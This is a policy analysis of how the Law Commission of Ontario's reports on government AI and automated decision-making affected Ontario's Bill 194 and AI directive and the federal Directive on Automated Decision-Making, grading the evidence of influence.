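# Influence and reception of the Law Commission of Ontario's work on AI and automated decision-making

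## What did the Law Commission of Ontario recommend, and how can its influence be judged?

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) is an independent agency in Toronto that researches the law of the Canadian province of Ontario and recommends changes to it. Since 2019 it has published reports and submissions on automated decision-making (ADM), meaning the use of software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to make or support a decision about a person. A government might use such software to decide who receives a benefit, to flag families at risk of child neglect, or to advise a judge on bail. The LCO cannot make law, so its advice takes legal effect only if a legislature, a ministry or a court acts on it. Evidence of its influence therefore has to come from other people's documents.

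### Status and funding

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) opened on 7 September 2007 and has its offices at Osgoode Hall Law School, part of York University. No statute created it. In a strategic plan written after its first five years, the LCO traced its authority to a Foundation Agreement among the Law Foundation of Ontario, the provincial Ministry of the Attorney General, Osgoode's dean, the Law Deans of Ontario and the law society, which regulates the province's lawyers. The agreement gives the LCO a mandate to recommend reforms, stimulate debate and promote legal scholarship. The last two can happen without any change in the law. Bruce Elman, one of the LCO's past leaders, similarly said when it marked its first decade that the number of recommendations that had become law was "not the only measure" of its impact.

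The ministry was one of the LCO's original funders and lent it a lawyer. The Law Commission of Ontario's current web page *How We Make Change Happen* lists the Law Foundation, the Law Society and Osgoode as funders, with in-kind support from Osgoode and York, but no longer lists the ministry. Under the Law Commission of Ontario's *Good Governance Policy* (2025), the ministry still appoints a board member, as does every other partner to the agreement, and the board makes the final decision on every report. Deputy attorneys general and appeal judges have sat on the board, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Our Team* (2025). The LCO therefore has regular contact with senior officials, and any influence it has may come partly through conversations that leave no public record.

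Ontario's government appears to have no duty to answer an LCO report. The LCO's governance policy, which cites the Foundation Agreement throughout, requires the board to report annually to the partners but mentions no obligation on the ministry to reply. By contrast, section 5 of the *Law Commission of Canada Act* (1996) requires the federal Minister of Justice to respond to any report the federal commission submits, and section 25 requires the minister to table that response in both Houses of Parliament. In Britain, the Lord Chancellor must tell Parliament each year how far the government has implemented the Law Commission's proposals, a duty that produced the UK Government's *Report on implementation of Law Commission proposals*. Without a similar duty in Ontario, a researcher cannot count on an official list of accepted and rejected recommendations, and has to reconstruct one from statutes,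 directives, consultation papers and citations.

### The AI work in order

The LCO published its first large report on the subject, *The Rise and Fall of Algorithms in American Criminal Justice*, in October 2020, after some events and short papers in 2018 and 2019. According to Law Times' *AI use in U.S. criminal justice reinforced racialized decision-making*, Nye Thomas, the LCO's executive director, concluded that a wide range of people should help develop such systems, not just a few developers working in private.

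In November and December 2020, the LCO ran four workshops with the Ontario Digital Service, a provincial government body. Invitees included government lawyers, policymakers, operational managers and technology specialists, according to Law Times' *Law Commission of Ontario releases report on AI and automated decision-making systems*. A summary followed in March 2021.

The LCO then published the two reports that matter most here. *Regulating AI* (Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay, 2021), an issue paper published that April, set out a general scheme for governing public-sector systems. *Accountable AI* (Law Commission of Ontario, 2022), published that June, applied the scheme to Ontario law and made 19 recommendations. In November 2021, the LCO also published a comparison of European and Canadian AI regulation with a research chair at the University of Ottawa.

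The Commission's later work includes a submission on Bill 194, Ontario's 2024 bill on public-sector AI; a human rights impact assessment for AI systems (the HRIA, November 2024); and *AI in Criminal Justice: Final Report and Recommendations* (October 2026).

### What the two main reports asked for

Thomas and colleagues based their case on a gap in coverage. Canada's one significant instrument, the Treasury Board of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Federal Directive), had been in effect since April 2019 but applied only to federal institutions. Provinces, municipalities, police services and child welfare agencies had no equivalent. Thomas and colleagues did not think lawsuits could fill the gap, because challenging a complex system in court is an enormous practical burden for a person. They also did not trust ethics guidelines, which lacked detail and depended on voluntary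 compliance.

The Law Commission of Ontario proposed baseline duties for every government AI or automated decision-making system, with further duties as the risk rises. Governments would have to keep a public "AI register", a website listing the systems in use, and disclose details of each system, such as its training data and the factors it uses. Before using a system, a public body would have to complete an impact assessment, a structured examination of what the system is for and whom it could harm, and publish the result on the register. The Commission also called for data standards, regular audits, independent oversight, remedies for people whose rights a system violates, and an explicit commitment to comply with human rights legislation and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Procurement rules would stop vendors from using trade secrets to block scrutiny.

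The paper supported independent oversight but left open which institution should provide it. It did not cover private-sector AI or the detailed rules that particular fields, such as criminal evidence, would need.

*Accountable AI* is more specific, because its recommendations concern one province. Many of them refer to a "Trustworthy AI Framework", a set of commitments on government AI that Ontario released for consultation in May 2021. The table groups the recommendations by subject and shows the corresponding demand from the year before.

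| Subject | Thomas and colleagues, April 2021 | Law Commission of Ontario, June 2022 (recommendation number) |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A statute as the foundation | Put the Trustworthy AI Framework into legislation and regulations (2, 10); deploy no high-risk system before the framework is in place (1); create a framework for criminal justice (4); cover municipalities, agencies, courts and tribunals (5) |
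| Provincial AI directive | Provinces to write their own rules | A directive for provincial agencies that other public bodies can use as a template (13) |
| Public disclosure | Mandatory AI registers; disclosure of data and tools | The same, within a comprehensive regulatory regime (11) |
| Impact assessment | Mandatory, detailed and public | The same, with prohibited and high-risk systems identified (11) |
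| Human rights | Explicit compliance with the Charter and human rights law | A provincial strategy, including an Ontario-made human rights impact assessment and bias testing (12) |
| Procedural fairness | Notice, explanation and remedies | Rules on notice and reasons in the directive (13); joint study of evidence, appeals and human oversight (14) |
| Crown liability | None | No immunity from negligence claims over government AI (16) |
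| Engagement and support | Broad public participation | Transparency and public engagement (3, 9); help for municipalities and agencies (6); public performance measures (7); an expert task force (8); training for judges and lawyers (18) |
| Monitoring | Audits and evaluation | Keep civil procedure, evidence law and AI in the justice system under review (15, 17, 19) |

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) recommended that the government, the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC), technologists and affected communities develop the human rights strategy together. They would decide how to measure bias, what evidence a discrimination case over an AI system should require, and which systems the province should prohibit. The LCO, the OHRC and the Canadian Human Rights Commission had already announced a joint project on AI in December 2021.

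Procedural fairness is the duty of a public body to treat a person fairly when making a decision, for instance by giving notice and reasons. On this topic the LCO mostly asked questions. It asked whether it is enough to tell people that software played a part in a decision, or whether they must also learn what data it used and how it weighed that data. It also asked what counts as a "reason" when a system cannot readily be explained. Recommendation 13 listed such questions for the directive's drafters to answer, so a later Ontario rule on notice could address the topic without following any particular LCO position.

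The LCO's recommendation on Crown liability is much more definite. Ontario had recently passed the Crown Liability and Proceedings Act, 2019 ("the Crown" is the state as a party in court). The LCO saw a risk that the province could use the Act to bar negligence claims by people harmed by a government AI system, and recommended that it not do so.

This difference in firmness affects how easily the recommendations' influence can be traced. In recommendations 15, 17 and 19, the LCO largely asks people to watch developments, and in recommendation 14 it asks officials, lawyers, judges and technologists to meet and consider a list of issues. It is hard to observe whether anyone has followed such advice. Legislation, a directive, mandatory registers, impact assessments and the liability rule are better tests, since a reader can check whether Ontario has them. The LCO also declined to recommend a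 separate individual right to contest AI decisions, a measure that was gaining attention elsewhere, because it thought too many legal and technical questions remained open. If Ontario created such a right, the 2022 report would be an unlikely source.

### Binding law and internal policy

Statutes and regulations bind the people and bodies they cover, and courts can enforce them. The Treasury Board's authority for the Federal Directive comes from section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, according to Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap*. Most federal departments must comply with the Directive, but the sanctions for failing to do so are internal to government. Thomas and colleagues quoted the law professor Teresa Scassa as saying that directives "do not create actionable rights for individuals or organizations". Someone who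 loses a benefit because of a faulty system has no right to a remedy under the Directive, but can still challenge the decision in court on other grounds, such as discrimination.

For contrast, the paper cites Washington State's House Bill 1655, which would have let an injured person sue the agency and seek the return of a lost benefit. At the other end of the range, the European Commission expert group's ethics guidelines were voluntary.

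The LCO recommended a "mixed model". Legislation would be the foundation, because it gives every department the same direction and any later change has to go through the legislature. Directives, guidelines and technical standards would add detail suited to each setting. The LCO cited British guidance on buying AI systems as a useful instrument of this kind. It assumed that no single statute or rule could govern such varied technology.

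A provincial government could adopt one part of the mixture without fully adopting the other. It could issue a directive that satisfied recommendation 13 but left recommendations 2 and 10 unmet. It could also pass a statute with so little in it that most of the real duties sat in policies the government could rewrite without a vote.

### Four grades of influence

Adoption, the strongest grade, means that a public body put a recommendation into a law, directive or rule, and a document links that step to the LCO. Citation means only that a document names an LCO publication, whether or not its author follows the advice. Participation means that a public body consulted the LCO, received a submission from it or worked with it. Convergence, the weakest grade, means that a rule resembles an LCO recommendation, but no document shows that the LCO caused it.

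One event can fall under more than one grade, and it is easy to read too much into participation. The 2020 workshops count as participation, but they do not show who learned from whom. Officials also advised the LCO, and the advisory panel for *Accountable AI* included a senior manager in the Ontario government, a lawyer from the OHRC and a general counsel from the federal Department of Justice. If one of those institutions later used language like the LCO's, the LCO may have picked it up from that institution. The grades probably also undercount influence, since officials can borrow an idea without crediting anyone.

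Similar wording proves little about influence, as AI registers show. If Ontario required every ministry to publish a list of its AI systems, the rule would match what Thomas and colleagues recommended in April 2021. But they cited both a register that Amsterdam and Helsinki had already developed together and Ontario's existing public catalogue of its own algorithms. In August 2021, the Open Government Partnership and two research bodies, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, published a survey of what governments had tried. Its eight mechanisms, which the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) later listed in its own report, included public transparency, impact assessments, audits, independent oversight and procurement conditions, all of which the LCO had also recommended. An official drafting the new rule could have started from any of these sources.

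Such a rule would count as convergence unless a document named the LCO. A match on a less common recommendation would be stronger evidence of influence, though it still would not count as adoption. Recommendation 16, for example, concerns one Ontario statute and one kind of claim. An amendment that kept negligence suits over government AI outside that statute would have far fewer plausible sources than another register would.

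## How much of the advice reached Ontario's laws and directives?

Ontario's government introduced Bill 194 in May 2024, two years after *Accountable AI*, and the bill received royal assent on 25 November. Its first schedule created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA), which contains the province's rules on public-sector AI. The LCO filed two submissions on the bill and testified before a legislative committee, but the Act contains none of the amendments the LCO proposed.

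### What the Act requires

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* deals with AI in four sections. Under section 5, a public body must tell the public about its use of an AI system, set up an accountability framework, take steps to manage risk and obey any ban on particular uses. Section 6 adds another disclosure duty and requires a person to oversee the system. Sections 7 and 8 let the provincial cabinet and the responsible minister set the details through regulations and technical standards.

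Nobody owes any duty under sections 5 and 6 until one of those regulations names a body. Section 5 applies only to bodies that cabinet has "prescribed", meaning named in a regulation, and only when they use AI in prescribed circumstances. Regulations also determine what the public learns, what an accountability framework contains and which uses are prohibited. Cabinet can also specify circumstances in which a body is exempt from disclosure.

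Two provisions of EDSTA limit the consequences of breaching it. Under section 12, it creates no private law duty of care, which a person must establish to sue for negligence. Under section 13, a breach does not affect the validity of a decision. Someone who loses a benefit because of a badly governed system therefore cannot sue or overturn the decision based on a breach of EDSTA alone. In 2022 the LCO had asked Ontario not to shield itself from negligence claims over AI. Section 12 does not grant immunity, but Bill 194 left the Crown Liability and Proceedings Act unchanged and gave injured people no new ground for a claim.

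### The two submissions

The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations*, dated 11 June 2024, made eleven recommendations. The LCO objected that the AI part of the bill was a page and a half long and left most important decisions to regulations, which Ontarians might have no chance to review. It also compared the bill with the province's own Trustworthy AI Framework, which promised "no AI in secret" and a process for challenging decisions made with AI. The bill did not guarantee such a process or require explanations. Nye Thomas made the same comparison in Law360 Canada's *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*.

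A second *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), dated 15 November, reduced the list to ten and supplied draft wording for seven of them. The draft would have applied section 5 to every public sector entity that uses AI, whether or not a regulation named it. Each entity would have had to complete an impact assessment covering privacy, human rights and procedural fairness before putting a system into use. An AI Commissioner, independent of the government and answerable to the Legislature, would have overseen the scheme and reviewed the Act within two years, with the review due in November 2026.

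The LCO also wanted the Act to cover police, courts and tribunals. It argued that EDSTA's definition of a public sector entity left them out because it draws on two freedom of information statutes that, on the LCO's reading, do not include them. That reading looks doubtful for municipal police, since the municipal statute lists police service boards among its institutions. Cabinet could probably bring those boards under section 5 by regulation, but it has not.

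### What happened in committee

The Standing Committee on Justice Policy heard the LCO on Friday 15 November, the date of the second submission. Members had until the following Tuesday to file amendments, and under the Legislature's timetable no one could move new ones when the committee voted on 21 November. The LCO's draft wording arrived very late, though officials had received its main requests in June.

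Thomas told members that the bill "just isn't quite at the starting line yet", according to the official Hansard transcript, *JP055* (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). He asked for a short set of common principles rather than anything like the European Union's 140-page AI Act. His colleague Susie Lindsay said that the LCO would support the bill if the committee accepted all its amendments. Aris Babikian, a government member, replied that regulations were the best place for the witnesses' suggestions.

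Charles Finlay, who runs a cyber security centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, gave the fullest defence of the government's approach. He argued that attackers change their methods quickly, that a government can amend regulations faster than statutes, and that the Charter and human rights law already protect people. Lindsay answered that human rights law works after someone has suffered harm and brought a claim. She added that governments in Australia, Denmark and the Netherlands had used discriminatory AI systems despite having similar laws. Finlay's argument is more persuasive for cyber security than for AI disclosure. A duty to list AI systems publicly would not go out of date each time the technology changed, and Finlay gave a qualified yes when a member asked whether the Act should contain principles for AI.

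During the voting, one member, Kristyn Wong-Tam of the opposition New Democratic Party (NDP), cited the LCO's evidence on human rights in support of an amendment on independent oversight (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *JP057*, 2024). A government member objected that human rights belonged to a later debate on the preamble. The NDP did not have enough votes to pass the amendment on its own, and it failed.

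The committee then rejected, by six votes to one, an NDP amendment that overlapped heavily with the LCO's requests. It would have required independent compliance reviews, respect for human rights, public notice of draft regulations, and risk assessments before public bodies developed or used AI. Brian Riddell, speaking for the government side, said it duplicated existing frameworks and would reduce flexibility. Chris Glover, who moved it, credited the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), the independent officer who oversees the province's access and privacy laws. The opposition's amendment to add human rights to the preamble also failed. Bill 194 was enacted as the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024). Its preamble calls for responsible, transparent and accountable AI that protects privacy, but does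 not mention human rights.

### The privacy commissioner's objections

The IPC wanted the Act itself to require that public-sector AI be valid, reliable, safe, protective of privacy, transparent, accountable and "human-rights-affirming". Thomas endorsed that list when Glover put it to him. The IPC also wanted to help oversee the Act, but the government side resisted. Will Bouma, a government member, argued that elected politicians should be responsible for oversight. According to Glover, the province's human rights commissioner backed the governance amendment.

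These objections had no more effect than the LCO's. In *Ontario's new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force*, Cardy (2025), a lawyer at Dentons, found only one notable change between the original bill and the final text, the exclusion of the Legislative Assembly from the Act. Cardy added that the final version did not address the IPC's concerns.

The IPC, which has statutory powers and reports to the Legislature, gave similar advice and also failed to get it adopted, so the outcome is weak evidence of the LCO's standing with the government. The overlap also makes any later influence by the LCO harder to trace. If Ontario eventually writes human rights into its AI rules, the IPC will be at least as likely a source as the LCO.

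### What is in force in late 2026

Cardy gives 29 January 2025 as the date EDSTA came into force. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of national and regional AI policies, also gives January 2025. Neither makes an exception for the AI sections. But Bill 194 allowed cabinet to bring different sections into force on different days, so only the proclamation would confirm whether each section is in force. The answer has little practical effect yet, because sections 5 and 6 bind only prescribed bodies.

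The Government of Ontario's guidance page *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* describes two regulations that took effect on 1 July 2026, neither of which is about AI. One requires hospitals, universities, colleges, school boards and children's aid societies to assess their cyber security and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The other requires school boards to tell families when sharing a student's digital information with outside software. The OECD's entry, updated in September 2026, still describes the Act's benefits as conditional on whether "regulations are approved".

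Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, drew the same conclusion in April 2026. Urosevic (2026) reported in *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns* that he praised the government's effort but called EDSTA "no more than an empty shell". The LCO had warned in June 2024 that nothing guaranteed the regulations would cover the missing subjects. More than two years later, Ontario has used the Act to regulate cyber security and children's data, but not AI.

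### The provincial AI directive

Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive sets requirements for ministries and provincial agencies, and the government suggests that other organisations use the directive's principles to write their own policies. This is close to the template directive that the LCO requested in recommendation 13 of its 2022 report.

EDSTA lets the minister issue directives on cyber security and on technology for children, but not on AI, so the AI directive does not derive from it. Municipalities, school boards and hospitals may borrow from the directive, but the province does not describe it as binding on them.

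The directive resembles recommendation 13, but the similarity does not show that the LCO influenced it. The government's description of the directive does not credit the LCO, and the Federal Directive had been an obvious model since 2019. The table compares the directive with five other recommendations.

| LCO recommendation (2022 number) | Provincial provision | Legal force | Grade of influence |
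|---|---|---|---|
| Put AI rules into legislation (2, 10) | EDSTA, sections 5 to 8 | Statute, but no duties until regulations name the bodies | Participation; convergence on the basic idea |
| Public AI register and disclosure (11) | Duty to inform the public in section 5; no register | None until regulations apply it | Convergence on disclosure; register unmet |
| Mandatory impact assessments (11) | Accountability framework and risk steps in section 5; no named assessment | None until regulations apply it | Partial convergence |
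| Provincial AI directive usable as a template (13) | Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive | Internal rules for ministries and provincial agencies | Convergence |
| Ontario-made human rights impact assessment (12) | HRIA, published by the LCO and the OHRC | Voluntary | Participation |
| Framework for AI in criminal justice (4) | None | None | Unmet |

### Public disclosure, from 2021 to the present

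Disclosure is the easiest recommendation to trace, because the LCO has repeated it at each stage, starting with calls for mandatory registers in its 2021 and 2022 reports.

By November 2024 the request had become a draft clause. Before using a system, a public body would have had to post it on a provincial register and notify anyone subject to a decision that the system made or assisted. The notice would have told them of their right to contest the decision. For higher-risk systems, the body would also have had to publish an explanation of how the system worked, a description of the training data, any audit results and the impact assessment. It would have had to update the entry after any material change.

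The enacted clause requires a prescribed body to "provide information to the public about their use" of an AI system, in accordance with the regulations. It does not mention a register, though section 6 can require additional disclosure, again in circumstances that cabinet chooses. Ontario has accepted the principle of disclosure in a statute, but no public body is yet required to disclose anything under it.

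The government wrote its disclosure clause before the LCO commented on the bill, so the LCO's submissions could not have prompted it. The 2021 and 2022 reports could have contributed, but so could Ontario's own framework or the European registers that Thomas and colleagues cited. In October 2026, the LCO again asked for a public register, this time for AI in criminal justice.

### The human rights impact assessment

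In 2022 the LCO asked the province to develop an Ontario-made human rights assessment for AI. The LCO produced one itself, with the OHRC, in November 2024. The assessment is a two-part questionnaire for public and private organisations. The first part covers the purpose of a system, its risk to human rights, whether it treats protected groups differently and whether the law permits any difference in treatment. The second part covers how the organisation will address any problems it finds, through internal review, disclosure, better data, consultation and testing.

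The HRIA addresses the weakness Lindsay described to the committee, since an organisation can complete it before anyone has suffered discrimination. It has no legal force of its own, but Cabinet could require a human rights assessment without amending EDSTA by prescribing one as a risk management step under section 5.

The HRIA is not mentioned in two places where a mention would be natural. The province's guidance page on EDSTA refers organisations to the AI directive and the IPC's privacy guidance, but not to the HRIA. Parsons's advice in April 2026, as Urosevic reported it, was to follow principles from Canada's privacy commissioners and joint principles from the IPC and the OHRC, and to carry out privacy and algorithmic impact assessments. The joint principles were new that January, according to Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026), so the OHRC, the LCO's partner on the HRIA, has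 since issued AI guidance with another body. Organisations may still be using the HRIA, since a voluntary questionnaire can be in use without leaving a public trace.

### The 2026 report on criminal justice

The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) returned to the subject of police and courts in *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), released on 22 October. The LCO heard from more than 1,400 people, according to *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026), from the Canadian Bar Association's CBA National. CBA National also reported that Crown prosecutors may use approved prompts in Microsoft Copilot to draft legal memos and do research, and that courts have already used AI to help write judgments.

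According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview*, six of the 29 recommendations concern provincial legislation. Others call for risk categories, standard assessments, a dedicated supervisory body and more support for defence lawyers, and four concern AI evidence. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) reports that the LCO wants Ontario either to amend EDSTA or to pass complementary laws. The legislation would include a precautionary principle and mandatory risk categories. Police services would report on their AI use to two existing oversight bodies, the Inspector General of Policing and the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency, which would publish annual reports.

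Ryan Fritsch and Thomas also wrote in the report that no Canadian government had enacted laws or regulations on the use of AI by police or criminal courts. They were in effect acknowledging that recommendation 4 from 2022, which called for a framework for AI in criminal justice, was still unmet.

Officials knew about the work well before its release. The advisory committee included staff from the Ministry of the Attorney General and the Ministry of the Solicitor General, as well as the Toronto police service's chief information security officer. An official from the Attorney General's ministry also contributed to the issue papers. Their participation commits neither ministry to the recommendations. So's article, published four days after the release, records no government response. Only six weeks have passed since the release, and Ontario has no apparent duty to reply, so silence would not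 mean that the government had rejected the recommendations.

### Does the lack of binding law matter?

One fair criticism is that after six years of reports, no binding Ontario rule on AI can be traced to the LCO. The usual defence is that an advisory body can change what officials do without changing a statute. The directive is the best evidence for that defence in Ontario, but it shows only that the government's approach converged with the LCO's advice. The HRIA is certainly the LCO's work, but its effect depends on organisations choosing to use it.

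The defence is also hard to reconcile with the LCO's preference for legislation as the foundation. Even if the LCO had inspired all of Ontario's AI directive, the province would still fall short of what the LCO recommended.

The criticism is weaker if it implies that better advice would have succeeded, because the government side also voted down the IPC's proposals. However, according to Urosevic, the IPC has already enforced its position on impact assessments in a decision about biometric exam monitoring at McMaster University. The LCO has no comparable power and relies on persuading others to act.

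Cabinet could still enact much of what the LCO asked for in 2024 without another vote in the Legislature. Section 7 of EDSTA allows it to create a register, require impact assessments and ban particular uses. An AI Commissioner, a mandatory review or a human rights commitment in the preamble would require amending the Act. Babikian told the LCO that its suggestions belonged in regulations. An AI regulation whose consultation papers credited the LCO would be the first clear case of Ontario adopting the LCO's proposals.

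## Did the work change the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making?

The federal Directive moved closer to some of the LCO's positions between 2021 and 2025, most clearly on human rights and on publishing impact assessments before a system goes live. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), which maintains the Directive, did not name the LCO in its two 2022 consultation summaries or in its fall 2024 presentation of proposed changes. This evidence shows convergence but does not establish that the LCO's work influenced the changes.

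### How the Directive works

The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers any system that makes or helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Software that summarises an applicant's file is covered even if an officer has the final say, but a chatbot that sends people to government websites is not. The Directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems. It also excludes systems that predate April 2020, unless a department has significantly modified them since.

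Before a system goes into use, the department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire. The current version has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 75, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels: Level I (little or no impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75% and Level IV (very high) above that. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score.

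That reduction can change what the department has to do. A system with 90 risk points scores 53% and is at Level III. The reduction brings it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while a Level II system can decide without direct human involvement.

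Early compliance with the Directive was low. By spring 2022, departments had published only five AIAs, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of TBS's policy staff. They attributed this to the exemption for older systems, the pandemic and possibly departments not knowing the Directive existed. TBS had not disciplined anyone under the Directive.

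### What the LCO thought of it in 2021

Thomas and colleagues proposed a scheme with the same basic structure as the Directive, in which duties increase with risk. They objected that the Directive applied only to federal institutions and gave injured people no right to a remedy.

Some of the LCO's recommendations were already in the Directive. For example, the LCO proposed procurement rules on trade secrets, but the Directive already had a similar requirement that departments secure access to proprietary software, which Bitar and colleagues described as a transparency measure. On this point, the LCO is more likely to have learned from TBS than the other way round.

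### What the two reviews changed

TBS at first had to review the Directive every six months, and since 2023 has had to review it every two years. The first review ended with a revised text in March 2021, a month before the LCO's paper. The second produced guidelines but no amendments. The third, from 2022 to April 2023, was therefore the first that could have put the LCO's advice into the Directive. The fourth ran from summer 2024 into 2025.

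| LCO position, 2021 | Third review | Fourth review |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an impact assessment before using a system | Adopted: departments must publish the AIA before launch | Departments must now also approve the AIA when they review it |
| Commit explicitly to human rights law | Left for a future review | New wording proposed for two clauses; new AIA questions |
| Keep a public register of systems | Left for a future review | Not among the seven topics |
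| Independent oversight | External complaints body ruled outside TBS's mandate | Compliance reports to TBS proposed |
| Cover provinces, municipalities and police | No change; decisions about federal employees added | No change; removal of the exemption for Agents of Parliament proposed |

The third review's amendments took effect on 25 April 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The largest change extended the Directive to internal services such as hiring and security screening. TBS was responding to news that departments were using AI to recruit staff, and to complaints from ministers' offices, academics and journalists. The LCO had also complained about scope, but it was concerned about governments the Directive did not cover, which a Treasury Board instrument could not bind.

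The changes to the Directive's rules on explanations match the LCO's work more closely. The Directive had always required a "meaningful explanation" of a decision without defining one. After the third review, a department that refuses someone a benefit has to explain the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main factors behind the decision. It must also tell the person how to challenge the result. The LCO had raised similar questions in *Accountable AI*.

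*Accountable AI* cannot be the origin of the rule, because the LCO published it in June 2022 and TBS had already proposed criteria covering the data and how the system processed it when consultation opened that April. The 2021 paper appeared early enough, and it called for disclosure of training data and decision factors. But other critics preceded the LCO. In May 2020, Karanicolas assessed the Directive critically in *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine* and complained about how little governments disclosed about their systems. Bitar and colleagues cite Karanicolas and Teresa Scassa, but no LCO publication.

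At least one proposal in the fourth review did not bring the Directive closer to the LCO's position. TBS suggested dropping the requirement to release government-owned source code, reasoning that no other federal code was subject to such a rule.

It also proposed a list of unacceptable uses of AI, including social scoring, emotion recognition and predicting from AI profiling alone whether someone will commit an offence. The LCO had asked governments to identify prohibited systems, but the categories match the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act almost exactly, so the EU is a much more likely source. TBS planned to put the list in a separate directive, the Directive on Service and Digital.

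### Who took part in the consultations

The third review had two rounds of consultation. The first ran between April and July 2022, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. It drew 20 submissions, of which 13 (65%) came from the federal government, five (25%) from civil society and academia, and two (10%) from other governments, according to the Secretariat's *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022). That summary doesn't name the submitters, so the LCO could have been one of the five from civil society and academia.

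The second round, in fall 2022, had a narrower group of respondents. A second Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat summary, also titled *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), records 17 written submissions. About ten came from federal bodies, three from Agents of Parliament (independent officers such as the Privacy Commissioner), two from unions and two from academics. TBS also held roundtables and named some of the participants, including the Canadian Human Rights Commission, the government's Advisory Council on AI and the Open Government Partnership. The LCO is not among those named, but TBS did not present the list as complete.

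The LCO could still have influenced the changes without being named in these papers, because consultation summaries rarely credit individual contributors. But TBS did name an outside source when it drew on one directly. In the first summary, it explained that a new impact category, covering the equality, dignity and autonomy of public servants, came from the Good Work Charter of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation. TBS later added privacy and extended the category to everyone affected by a decision. The summary documents how an outside body's language entered the federal scheme, and no comparable document exists for the LCO.

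In a second case of this kind, the University of Ottawa says that TBS's guide to peer review builds on the work of two of its researchers, Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar, and their laboratory. The university has an interest in making this claim, but it names both the contributors and the document.

### Following one recommendation: human rights

Human rights is the best test of the LCO's influence, because the subject appears in its 2021 critique and in both reviews. The March 2021 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments to test their data for "unintended data biases" and to monitor whether a system complied with the Directive and with the legislation governing the institution and program. Neither clause mentioned human rights. Federal departments were already subject to human rights law, but an explicit clause would make them check for violations before and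 during a system's use.

Testing a system for bias does not fully establish whether it discriminates unlawfully. Statistical bias is a skew in data or in a system's errors. Legal discrimination is a disadvantage that falls on a protected group and that the organisation cannot justify. A system can predict equally well for every group and still apply a rule that unlawfully excludes people with a disability. Respondents in the first 2022 consultation raised the same distinction and asked TBS for guidance on it.

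They also asked TBS to strengthen "the integration of human rights considerations" in the Directive. TBS listed this among suggestions for future reviews, without attributing it to anyone. The wording is so general that it could have come from the LCO, a human rights body or a department's own lawyers. The April 2023 amendments extended bias testing from the data to the underlying model, but the two clauses still did not mention human rights.

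Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a testing clause that would require departments to look for anything that might "infringe human rights and freedoms", and a monitoring clause that would have them verify compliance with "human rights obligations". Thomas and colleagues had asked for something very close to this more than three years earlier.

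The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat followed with detailed questions for the AIA, set out in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (spring 2025). Departments must describe the effect of a decision on rights and freedoms and list the human rights frameworks they assessed. They must say whether biases in the training data could lead to discrimination and, if they answer no, explain how they checked. They must also say whether the system performs differently for different groups and, if it does, whether the difference is justified.

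That last sequence, from a difference in treatment to its justification, also appears in the HRIA of November 2024, but Canadian discrimination cases generally follow the same order. TBS had also made human rights a topic of the review before its survey opened on 19 November, so the HRIA is unlikely to be the reason the subject was included. It could have affected the later drafting, but there is no record that it did.

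TBS issued the amended Directive in June 2025, but the proposals alone do not establish that both human rights clauses survived unchanged. There is better evidence of what changed in the AIA questionnaire, which grew from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in fall 2024 to the present 65 and 41. According to the TBS page on the current tool, dated October 2025, the AIA assesses rights and freedoms, and how well a system performs for clients with different "personal and intersectional identity factors", a phrase from the spring 2025 draft. TBS credits consultations with public institutions, academia and civil society on that page, but names no organisation.

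Even if TBS adopted everything it proposed, the result would be weaker than what the LCO wanted. Most of the human rights questions are in a scored questionnaire, where a worrying answer adds points and may raise the impact level but does not automatically stop the project. The Directive would also still be internal policy, not legislation.

### What TBS could not do

No review of the directive could have achieved two of the LCO's larger aims. Respondents in 2022 asked for rules on automation in criminal justice and for an external body to handle complaints about automated decisions. TBS placed both outside its mandate. The LCO needed Parliament or a provincial legislature to act on these subjects. TBS's refusal shows only that the LCO's advice went beyond what a Treasury Board directive can do, and was not a judgement on the advice's merits.

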